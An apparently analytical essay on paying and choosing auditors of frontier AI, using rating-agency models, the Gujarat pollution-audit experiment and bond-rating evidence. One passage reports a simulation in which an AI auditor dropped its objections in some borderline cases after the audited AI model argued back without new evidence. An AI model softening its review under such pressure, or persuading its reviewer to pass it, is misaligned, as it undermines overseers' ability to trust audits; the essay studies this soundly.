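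| Rises with the rating, secret | Two grades, split at 0.3 | One grade for everything |

In the bottom right cell, the seller is better off with an uninformative rater, even though it would profit from informative ratings if they were free. Under secret payments, the seller would add to the fee for high grades and end up paying more than it gained from the information.

A stronger concern for reputation has opposite effects under secret and public contingent payments. If the payments are secret, it makes the rater harder to influence and allows more grades. If they are public, it makes the rater's caution more expensive to offset, and the competitive rater offers no information once the number measuring this concern reaches 2.

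How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether a good report costs its readers money. A hospital may pay more for a system with a good report, and an insurer may charge a lower premium for one. Both lose money if the report was too generous, so an auditor that depends on their trust may be more cautious, like Kovbasyuk's rater. A regulator doesn't buy the system, but it may blame an auditor more for a missed danger than for a false alarm, which would also push the auditor towards caution.

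A fixed fee (κ = 0) gives exact reports only if the auditor has no other reason to shade them, so it does not restore full detail if AI auditors do lean towards caution. Suppose an auditor with no money at stake wants readers' estimate to be 0.05 below the truth. A fixed fee leaves that bias in place, and the report can distinguish at most three bands, the widest now at the bottom of the scale. A contingent fee with κ = 0.1 and λ = 1 would cancel the bias exactly.

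That is a weak argument for paying AI auditors according to the grade they give, because the payment would have to match the auditor's caution, which nobody has measured, and readers would have to see the contract. Contracts between AI developers and evaluators are usually confidential, so contingent fees today would fall under Kovbasyuk's case of secret contracts. Even small payments may do harm. Halliday and Lafky (2019) found in *Reciprocity through ratings* that modest side payments from sellers had large effects on ratings in the laboratory.

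Kovbasyuk recommends making the payments public. He notes that American law requires securities underwriters to disclose their commissions but does not require rating agencies to disclose their fees. A disclosure rule for AI audits would be cheap and would at least let readers check whether the fee was fixed.

### What a fixed fee leaves in place

Even a published fixed fee shows only part of what the auditor stands to gain. Suppose the auditor hopes for a second contract worth 0.5 to it, and its chance of getting that contract rises by 0.2 for each unit of rating. The expected gain per unit is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same κ as before, so the bias returns to 0.05 and the report to three bands. This happens without the developer offering a bonus, because the auditor only has to believe that a satisfied client is somewhat more likely to come back. Kovbasyuk cites a similar 2015 result by Frenkel,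 which finds that repeated dealings with a rating agency may allow some sellers to obtain inflated ratings.

The auditor may also hope to sell the developer software or advice, which adds to κ. If a sale is worth 1 and each unit of rating raises the chance of it by 0.1, κ doubles to 0.2. The bias is then 0.1, and the report can have only two bands. A fixed-fee audit can therefore be vaguer than a one-off audit on a contingent fee if the auditor hopes for a renewal and a software sale. Apollo Research refuses outcome-based pay, which rules out the contingent fee but not the incentives from renewals and other sales.

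The same arithmetic applies to an auditor such as METR, which takes no fee but needs companies to grant it access again.

Exit rights can have a similar effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses clauses that would ease developers' worries about damaging disclosures by letting them withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. But these clauses give an auditor that wants its work published a reason to keep the developer from withdrawing, and a fixed fee does not remove that reason.

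In principle, the remedy is to stop the developer's opinion of the report from affecting the auditor's future. A regulator could choose the auditor, the contract could rule out renewal, or the law could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Each removes one term from κ. The Illinois law lets the developer hire its own auditor, so the renewal term presumably remains.

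### Why a flat fee buys little searching

Ending the developer's control over the auditor's prospects removes a bias, but it may also remove a reason to work hard. Readers of the report seldom know how many tests the auditor ran or how inventive those tests were. If the fee is fixed, each extra week of testing reduces the auditor's profit.

An auditor that cares about accuracy still has some reason to search. An auditor with λ = 1 and no bias reports its best estimate exactly, and its expected loss is (1 − q²)/12, where q is the reliability of its evidence. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that loss by 0.047, so the auditor will do the extra work only if it costs less than 0.047, about a tenth of the second contract's value in the renewal example. The fee does not appear in this calculation, so doubling it would not lead to more testing. An auditor with λ = 0 would do none of the extra work.

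Weak effort probably also biases AI audits. In the band model, an auditor that learns nothing falls back on the average of 0.5, but a tester that stops early, like one with a small token budget, tends to make the system look safer than it is. A flat fee could therefore produce reassuring reports even if nobody wanted to please the developer.

Kovbasyuk suggests paying nothing for the grade an idle rater would give. In the public-payment example, the free grade covers everything up to 0.6. A rater that did no work would put the product at 0.5, issue the free grade and earn nothing. He also cites Bizzotto and Vigier (2017), who found that requiring fees upfront may lower welfare and weaken a rating agency's incentive to gather information.

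Penalties for missed problems can also motivate the auditor. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models a case in which someone who relies on the audit commits to checking the auditor's work with a known probability, and the auditor pays a penalty if the check exposes a failure. The auditor's effort equals the chance that the audited system is bad, times the penalty, times the probability of a check, divided by a number that measures how costly effort is. The fee doesn't affect effort in this model either. If one system in five is bad, the penalty is 10 and the cost number is 4, an auditor that expects checks 40% of the time will catch 20% of the bad systems, and one that expects checks 80% of the time will catch 40%.

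Bova and colleagues warn against paying the auditor for each problem it finds, because AI companies will probably learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the private regulators are looking. If a company behaves well whenever scrutiny is tight, the most diligent regulators catch nothing and earn nothing, so they have little reason to develop better tests. They recommend instead that governments reward a regulator unless they find that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. In effect, this is a fixed fee that the auditor can lose. The penalty depends on somebody discovering the miss, which may take years for a rare or well-hidden danger.

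Who orders the audit also matters. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh worked out the best way to pay a rating agency whose effort nobody can observe. Rating errors were larger when the firm ordered the rating than when investors did. In both cases, they were larger than would be best for society. The best pay scheme also made the agency slow to acknowledge its mistakes.

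Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors competing for developers' contracts will end up rubber-stamping. They lean towards having insurers or regulators pay for AI audits instead, since insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. They don't recommend a particular payment model, though, because the evidence on the alternatives is thin.

### What keeps an inspector on fixed pay working

Saak (2016), in *The Value of Delegated Quality Control and Market Size*, asks when a firm should hand its quality control to an outside auditor on fixed pay. His main application is food, where a dairy can test its own milk or pay someone else to. Each batch is good or bad by chance. Inspection costs money and is always accurate, but only the auditor knows whether it inspected and what it found. Customers learn a little about quality after they buy, and stop buying if the signs are bad enough.

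It takes a smaller threat to keep an auditor on a fixed fee honest than to keep a firm honest when it inspects its own goods. A firm that skips its inspection saves the cost of inspecting and also earns money from the bad batches it sells. An auditor that skips the inspection saves only that cost, because its fee does not depend on the verdict.

The auditor still needs some threat to make it inspect, and in Saak's model that threat is the loss of future income. Suppose that skipping an inspection saves the auditor 0.1 and raises by 10 percentage points the chance that customers lose trust and the contract ends. The auditor will inspect only if the rest of the contract is worth at least 1 to it after its own costs, ten times what it would save. A fee that only just covers the auditor's costs is not enough, because the auditor would lose nothing if the contract ended.

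This complicates the advice to cut the auditor off from future work. In Saak's model, future income makes the auditor careful because it stops when customers stop trusting the product. But if the developer can decline to renew an annual contract, the same income gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The best arrangement would be a long, well-paid engagement that the developer could not end over an unwelcome report. This may be hard to arrange by private agreement. Saak finds that if contracts are short and the necessary fee is high, the firm cannot credibly promise to keep renewing, and it inspects its own products instead.

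According to Saak, a firm does better with its own inspectors only if it sells often and customers later get precise information about quality. Serious AI failures are rare and hard to trace to a cause, so this reasoning favours an outside auditor, provided that readers learn enough from experience to hold either the developer or the auditor accountable.

In Saak's model, secret bribes weaken the case for an outside auditor but do not eliminate it, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep the deal. The firm may not pay once it has a favourable verdict, and an auditor paid in advance may not give one.

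In Saak's basic model, an unfavourable verdict comes with proof, such as a few spoiled cartons. The problem is harder if the auditor can also invent bad news, because it may then be tempted to underrate products as well as overrate them. Saak shows that in this case, fees that depend on the report make the auditor considerably cheaper to discipline. He and Kovbasyuk both find a use for such fees, though for different reasons. An AI auditor that had to back every serious finding with a test that others could rerun would be closer to Saak's basic case, in which fixed pay can work.

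An auditor with several clients needs a smaller fee from each, because customers are more likely to notice if it does careless work for all of them. AI auditors can work for only a handful of frontier developers, so they get less of this benefit than a food laboratory with hundreds of clients.

Saak's results also depend on the auditor reporting to the public. If it reports privately to the firm, and the firm passes the results on to customers, the auditor is tempted to skip the inspection and the firm is tempted to hide bad news. Hiring an outside auditor is then never worthwhile if the auditor has only one client. The same problem arises when outside findings reach the public only through a developer's system card.

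## Evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that receives audit results privately can also get a second audit and publish whichever report it prefers. Economists call this rating shopping, and it inflates published ratings even if every auditor is honest and works for a fixed fee.

### Shopping among honest auditors

Suppose two auditors each get a signal of a system's safety level with reliability q = 0.6, and their errors are independent. One sees 0.9 and the other 0.4, so their honest estimates are 0.74 and 0.44. A reader with both reports would estimate the safety level at 0.61, but the developer publishes only the report with the 0.74 estimate.

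The two signals agree 36% of the time, when both are right. Otherwise they are unrelated, and the higher one averages two-thirds. Across all systems, the higher of the two estimates therefore averages 0.564, although the true average is 0.5. With three auditors, it averages 0.596. Readers who know that the developer asked two auditors can correct for this, and would read a published 0.74 as about 0.70. They can't make the correction if they don't know how many reports the developer commissioned, which confidential contracts usually hide.

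Shopping for an auditor helps only when auditors disagree. If q is 0.9, the inflation falls from 0.064 to about 0.03, and with perfect evidence it disappears. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) used this link to explain why credit ratings became biased upward only shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. They argued that securities had become more complex, so honest forecasts differed more and issuers gained more by choosing among them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) added investors who take ratings at face value, and found that competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it makes shopping easier.

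Evidence about frontier AI is hard to interpret, so honest auditors probably disagree a good deal. But developers don't yet have many auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate frontier AI. If the field grows as they hope, developers will find it easier to shop for a favourable auditor. They want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. The Illinois law makes it harder to hide a finished audit, but a developer could still sound out several auditors before signing with one.

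### An experiment with factories in Gujarat

The auditors in this example never change how they report, but auditors in a real market can see which reports win business. The best evidence on how this affects their reporting comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

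Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the factory and the regulator. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

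The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

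The researchers also back-checked a sample of those factories to see how false the reports were under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Some very clean factories seem to have received a reading just under the limit, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a routine pass than to document an unusually low reading.

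Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

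About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. An honest AI audit would do less to change a developer's behaviour if nobody was willing to act on it.

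### Why the experiment does not isolate the fixed fee

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and say that the experiment cannot separate their effects. The package changed both terms in the formula for the auditor's bias, b = κ/(2λ). Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain by pleasing the factory (κ), and back-checks raised the penalty for being wrong (λ). The fee was also nearly double what factories usually paid, so auditors could afford to take the measurements and may have had more to lose if the regulator disqualified them. By the second year, the fee was no longer fixed.

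They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a factory can undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. Random assignment alone also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The results support taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company and checking the auditor's work. They provide little evidence about a developer that picks its own auditor and pays it a fixed fee.

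Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. The colleges could return to the same chimney within days and repeat the measurement with the same equipment. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests of an AI model if the developer kept that version available and gave the team access, but it could not use a measurement to check the auditor's judgement that the model poses no serious risk.

### When a rating agency began charging issuers

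In Gujarat, the choice of auditor, the fee and the checks all changed at once, whereas in the American bond market one major rating agency changed who paid it while a competitor did not. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, then rose after S&P switched until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain why the gap closed, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

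In a summary of the work covering bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, as with bonds likely to bring it higher fees.

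S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, so its higher ratings afterward were not necessarily less accurate. But if S&P had simply become less strict, its ratings should have risen for all kinds of bonds. They rose only where S&P or the issuer had more to gain, which is the best evidence that payment was the cause. This evidence still comes from a single switch by one agency half a century ago. If S&P also changed how it assessed riskier bonds in 1974, it would be wrong to attribute the result to the fee. The comparison also doesn't show how inflated Moody's own ratings were.

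Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. This shows that the ratings contained information about relative risk, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because raising every rating by one step would leave their order unchanged.

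The shift at S&P looks mild compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that investors used S&P's ratings to price bonds, so S&P had a reputation to lose, whereas the Gujarat regulator gave most audits only a cursory review.

### Influence without a fee

A client can also soften a verdict without paying anyone. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes simulations in which one AI model defended a decision and another audited it. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures accompanying new models. In every case, the audited model had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. In one case, a model due for release had passed its overall performance threshold but did worse for some small-business customers.

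The auditor often spotted the gap at once, and it wrongly passed none of 25 cases when the audited model could not reply. When the audited model could reply, the auditor dropped its objection in 12% of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this rate to 4%. In the small-business case, the audited model admitted the weakness and suggested disclosing it and testing more later, and the auditor turned its objection into a caveat.

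The samples are small. If the true rate of wrong passes without a reply were also 12%, a group of 25 would still contain none about 4% of the time. The cases were deliberately borderline, so the 12% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary audits. The simulations provide no evidence about payment, because they varied neither the fee nor who chose the auditor, and the AI auditor had no future contract to win.

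These sources suggest that the right of reply deserves attention even when someone else pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors in an audit without unduly influencing its conclusions. The blog post's author suggests one way to separate correction from undue influence. An auditor that objects because a requirement is unproven could pass the case only after receiving evidence on that point, or after withdrawing the requirement and explaining why. The author concedes that this may be too strict, since a new argument about old facts can be legitimate.

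### Should developers hire their own referees?

Several American proposals would let developers choose and pay an auditor from a list of state-licensed private organisations. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Weil argues that competition between auditors, which is meant to improve audits, would make them more lenient because auditors want repeat business and developers can shop around. Some versions would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, which Weil argues would replace a general incentive to reduce risk with an incentive to do only what earns the certificate.

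Supporters of licensing private auditors include the researcher Gillian Hadfield, the policy writer Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom. According to Weil, they argue that private auditors know the technology better than a government agency and can update their standards faster, and that the government can revoke an auditor's licence if it is too lenient. They also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests.

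Weil replies that a government able to tell which auditors are too lenient would already have much of the expertise that private auditors are meant to supply. Fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed UL when it began in 1894. Manufacturers pay UL today, but the people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want the UL mark to be reliable. Much of the harm from frontier AI, by contrast, could fall on people who never bought or used the system.

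The Gujarat experiment partly supports both sides. The state could already strike off dishonest auditors, and this threat did not stop them from reporting false results. But the regulator could check the auditors' work by having someone repeat a fifth of their measurements, without understanding pollution better than they did. This weakens Weil's objection where an audit consists of tests that others can rerun, though the objection is stronger where the auditor has to judge a system's overall risk.

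Brundage and colleagues propose a related check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The accounting precedent is mixed, and they note that the American body's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors inattentive to detail and too reliant on box-ticking.

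### Insurers, levies and customers

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer assess them, either with its own specialists or by hiring an outside evaluator. The insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment, because it loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it overestimates it. A developer paying for its own audit may not have that incentive.

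This works only for losses the insurer could pay. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the insurer could pay at most $10 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's is $10 million, so the premium would reflect only 1% of society's expected loss. Weil acknowledges that for such extreme risks, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he would keep public oversight for them. He also argues that many precautions, such as better containment during testing, reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm.

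An insurer that wants an accurate assessment may not want to publish it. If it kept the assessment private, the public would see at most a premium, which also reflects the insurer's costs and the policy's terms. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

A levy is another way to end direct payment from developer to auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the auditors, and auditors would rotate between companies after a set period. A developer could no longer punish an auditor by cancelling its contract. Rotation need not weaken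 an auditor's financial incentive to work carefully, because an auditor that did good work for one developer could expect the fund to send it to another. Developers could still jointly pressure the fund, especially if their contributions were voluntary.

A regulator could also run the pool, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. This is the only one of these alternatives that has been tested in a randomised experiment, although the experiment combined the pool with back-checks. Random assignment was easier there because dozens of audit firms could do the same job. Some AI evaluators specialise in a single type of risk, so some audits may have only one or two qualified candidates.

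Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by business customers in high-risk or regulated industries. Customers usually want to know whether a product is safe, but sometimes they just want it to pass the audit. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli suggests that the agency was serving investors who wanted those yields but would have had to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A hospital that could use an AI system only if an auditor had certified it might put similar pressure on the auditor. Fazeli's paper is an unpublished draft about one agency, so it is limited evidence against customer payment.

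Whoever pays, an auditor that needs the developer's permission to see its next model will still feel some pressure to soften its report.

### What a public payer should reward

If public money supports auditors, the government must still decide what to reward. In the 2024 version of their model, Bova and colleagues compare a bounty for each unsafe company caught with a fee that the auditor can lose, and they prefer the fee. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying more successful peers. A careful auditor earns 1 unit less than a careless one but catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless auditor never does. Unsafe companies develop AI faster, so they tend to win the race to market unless an auditor catches them and slows them down. The government cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones, but companies can see how careful their auditor is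 before they decide how safely to work.

The table uses Bova and colleagues' formulas to compare both schemes with a flat sum, each with a payment of 1.2. Each cell gives the careful auditor's profit first, then the careless auditor's.

| Payment | Companies are safe only under a careful auditor | Companies are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.2 and 1.2 |
| Bounty for each catch | −1 and 0 | −0.28 and 0 |
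| Sum taken back after a miss | 0.2 and 0 | −0.57 and 0 |

Flat support never makes care worthwhile, because both kinds of auditor get the same money and the careless one saves the cost of the work. A bounty can make care worthwhile if companies stay unsafe whoever audits them, but here it would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Once companies start behaving safely under careful auditors, no bounty is large enough.

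The refundable payment makes care worthwhile when companies respond to it. The payment has to exceed the cost of care, which is 1 in this example. If careless auditors caught 30% of unsafe companies, the payment would have to be about 1.1. Adding a bounty weakens the effect.

Even this scheme doesn't keep every auditor careful. If companies become safe regardless of who audits them, careless auditors have no unsafe work to miss, and they earn 1.2 while careful auditors earn 0.2. Auditors then copy the careless ones, and unsafe work can return. A much larger payment would keep more auditors careful, but those auditors would also slow companies down where the risk was too low to justify it.

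The model by Bova and colleagues fits frontier AI imperfectly. The benefits of supporting auditors weakened when they reduced the number of AI companies to about ten, and the frontier has only a handful of developers. The model also matches companies with auditors, so companies can't shop for one. In this respect, it is closer to the random assignment in Gujarat than to the Illinois law, under which developers hire their own auditors.

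Bova and colleagues assume that the government discovers misses by monitoring AI incidents. The second-year pay scheme in Gujarat also cut the pay of inaccurate auditors, but the researchers identified them through back-checks, without having to wait for an accident.

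## What reputation can and cannot discipline

In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. Outsiders can seldom do that for an AI audit, because public reports often leave out the details they would need, as Brundage and colleagues note. Reputation is then the main thing keeping the auditor honest. If readers find out that an auditor inflated a report, they may stop believing the auditor, and developers have little reason to pay for a report that nobody believes.

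### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor that readers trust earns a profit of π a year and values next year's money at δ times this year's, where δ is its discount factor. An inflated report brings in an extra g now. With probability d, readers find out, and the auditor loses all its profit from next year onwards. That profit is worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

today, so honesty pays only if

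g ≤ d · δπ/(1 − δ)

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, the auditor's future profit is worth 9. If g is 0.5, or half a year's profit, d must be at least 0.5/9, about 5.6%. The threshold is the same for an auditor considering inflating every report. The weight λ on accuracy, which limited the auditor's bias earlier, partly represents the expected loss of future profit, so λ is small wherever d is small.

Rare accidents make d small. Suppose an overrated system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident while in use, and investigators trace half of such accidents to a weakness that the auditor saw and played down. Then d is 1% and the auditor's expected loss is 0.09, less than a fifth of what it gains by inflating.

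An accident also doesn't prove that the auditor lied, because an honest auditor with noisy evidence will sometimes give a good rating to a system that later fails. Suppose readers abandon an auditor after any accident, and accidents follow 2% of honest good ratings and 8% of inflated ones. Inflating then raises the chance of losing all future business by six percentage points, just above the 5.6% threshold. But the honest auditor's future is now worth less than 9, because an accident could end its business too. The expected loss from inflating is therefore 0.46, which is too small to deter an auditor who would gain 0.5.

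Readers don't have to wait for accidents if they can check reports themselves. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender that may deceive and a receiver that publicly decides whether to inspect. The sender is indifferent between deceiving and being honest when the gain from deceiving equals the discounted probability of an inspection times the value of having its honesty confirmed. The probability of inspection plays the same role as d. In equilibrium, the receiver inspects less as the sender's reputation for honesty grows.

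### Building trust and then spending it

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) used a formal model to test rating agencies' long-standing argument that their reputation is too valuable for them ever to inflate ratings. The argument holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings for certain.

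In models of this kind, a better reputation leads to more inflation. Readers believe that some agencies are honest by nature but can't tell which. An inflated report from an auditor they barely trust persuades few of them, so it might bring in only 0.1. Once they trust the auditor, the same report brings in 0.5. If d is 3%, the expected loss from inflating is about 0.3 in both cases, provided a new auditor expects readers to trust it soon. The auditor therefore reports honestly while it builds trust and starts inflating once readers trust it.

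Income from other sources also discourages lenient audits, because the auditor would lose it too. If d is 1%, an auditor needs about 5.6 a year at stake to resist a gain of 0.5. If its frontier audits bring in 1, the other 4.6, or about four-fifths of the total, has to come from other income that depends on the same reputation. Donations can provide this, since METR's donors would probably leave if it turned out to have softened a report for a developer. Income from selling software to developers is less at risk, because a developer may not mind that its supplier was once a lenient auditor.

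Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the three main agencies gave a growing share of subprime mortgage securities the top AAA rating over the eight years they studied. This fits their prediction, although honest overconfidence about house prices could also explain it. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, by contrast, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay, and the distortion arises because issuers can withhold ratings. Much of the disagreement depends on how soon an inaccurate rating comes to light. Ordinary corporate bonds have a long record of defaults against which to judge an agency, but new kinds of security had almost none, and AI systems look more like the new securities in that respect.

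The value of a reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that for a rating agency it depends on the agency's fees, the likelihood of defaults, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. The table shows how much similar changes matter in the example with π = 1, δ = 0.9 and g = 0.5.

| Circumstances | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
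|---|---|
| Basic example | 5.6% |
| The auditor expects profits to grow by 5% a year | 2.9% |
| The auditor expects profits to halve next year and stay there | 11% |
| Readers find out ten years later | 16% |
| Readers forgive the auditor after three years | 21% |
| The person writing the report leaves after two years | 29% |

AI auditors that expect their market to keep growing therefore have a stronger reason to be honest now than they will when growth stops. The last row assumes that the person who writes the report shares fully in both the gain and the auditor's later profits, and cares about neither after leaving. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. A signed report stays attached to the person's name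 after they change jobs.

### One reputation for readers and another for clients

An auditor may want readers to think it strict and developers to think it lenient. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) shows that rating agencies may inflate ratings to build this double reputation, particularly in markets with few issuers. A repeat issuer can learn things about the agency that investors never see. Frenkel uses this to explain rating inflation in mortgage-backed securities, which had few issuers. Frontier AI auditors have even fewer potential clients. Each developer knows its own systems well enough to notice when a report is more favorable than the evidence supports, and will probably need another audit soon.

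An auditor can suffer from looking too accurate even if it has no private reputation. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, assume that a certifier charges a fixed fee upfront, so it gains nothing immediately from a favourable verdict. Good products always pass, and the probability of catching a bad one depends on the certifier's technology and hidden effort. The certifier's profit depends on how many sellers apply.

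Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, while sellers of bad products hope to be certified alongside them. If a certified product sells for 0.8 and certification costs 0.2, a seller with a worthless product applies only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of being certified. A certifier that seems likely to catch more than three-quarters of bad products loses these clients, so it may put in less effort to make future clients expect some mistakes. A certifier with a poor reputation works harder, because if sellers of good products stay away, its certificate is worth nothing to sellers of bad products either.

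Competition helps if each seller can use only one certifier. Good sellers then choose the more accurate one, and bad sellers have to follow them. If sellers can collect certificates from two certifiers, each certifier prefers to be less accurate than it would be alone, to offset what the other catches. Bouvard and Levy are more cautious about some of this in the published version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*. They write that a certifier's profit "can be" highest at a middling reputation and that the harm from multiple certificates "may" grow.

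An AI developer can have several evaluators test the same system. This is closer to the case where competition makes things worse, although the evaluators often look for different risks. In the theoretical model, sellers also know how good their product is and can decline to have it certified. An AI developer may not know how dangerous its system is. It also can't avoid an audit under the Illinois law, so a strict auditor would lose clients only to a more lenient one.

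### Why honesty may need high fees and few certifiers

The honesty condition is a reason to pay auditors well, since an auditor with a larger π has more to lose. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out how large the fee must be to keep a certifier honest when it can take bribes. Each period, a new producer arrives with a product whose quality is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The certifier offers an honest test for a fee p, but it can secretly sell a top certificate for a bribe instead. Buyers discover the quality after they buy and never trust the certifier again after one false certificate, so d is 1 in the honesty condition.

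If buyers trust the certifier, producers pay for the test only when their quality is above 2p. The rest sell without a certificate at the average quality of such products, which is p. A top certificate is worth 1, so the largest bribe a producer will pay is 1 − p. If testing costs nothing and the certifier keeps the whole bribe, the honesty condition becomes

1 − p ≤ p(1 − 2p) · δ/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, a certifier that charges 0.10 has future business worth 0.72, so it accepts a bribe of 0.90. It stays honest only if the fee is at least about 0.13. At the profit-maximizing fee of 0.25, its future business is worth 1.125 and the largest bribe is 0.75, so it refuses.

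Strausz's more surprising result is that the most profitable fee can be too low to keep the certifier honest. When the discount factor δ is 0.855, a certifier charging the most profitable fee, 0.25, expects future profits worth slightly less than the largest bribe, 0.75. Raising the fee to 0.29 lowers its profits slightly but reduces the largest bribe to 0.71, which makes honesty more profitable than taking the bribe. Pollrich and Wagner's *Informational opacity and honest certification* explains that at a higher fee, better products go uncertified, so a producer has less to lose by having no certificate and will pay less to get one. In this example, the effect matters only for discount factors between about 0.854 and 0.857. The minimum fee is more important in practice, because a developer that bargains down an auditor's fee may also remove the auditor's reason to stay honest.

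Splitting the market weakens a certifier's incentive to stay honest, just as a low fee does. If two certifiers share the work equally at δ = 0.9, each has half as much future profit to lose, but the bribe from a single producer is as large as before. At a fee of 0.25, each certifier's future profit is worth 0.56, less than the bribe of 0.75, and no other fee would keep them honest either. Strausz concludes that price competition will leave one certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which it can stay honest.

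That conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' call for a large and varied pool of AI auditors, which would bring in more expertise and avoid a single point of failure. Strausz's certifier is honest because buyers would abandon it after one lie. A regulator that requires an audit every year could hardly abandon the only auditor available, and if it forgave the auditor after a few years, the deterrent would be much weaker. A few well-paid auditors may therefore be better than either a monopoly or a large pool, though Strausz's model can't be used to work out how many.

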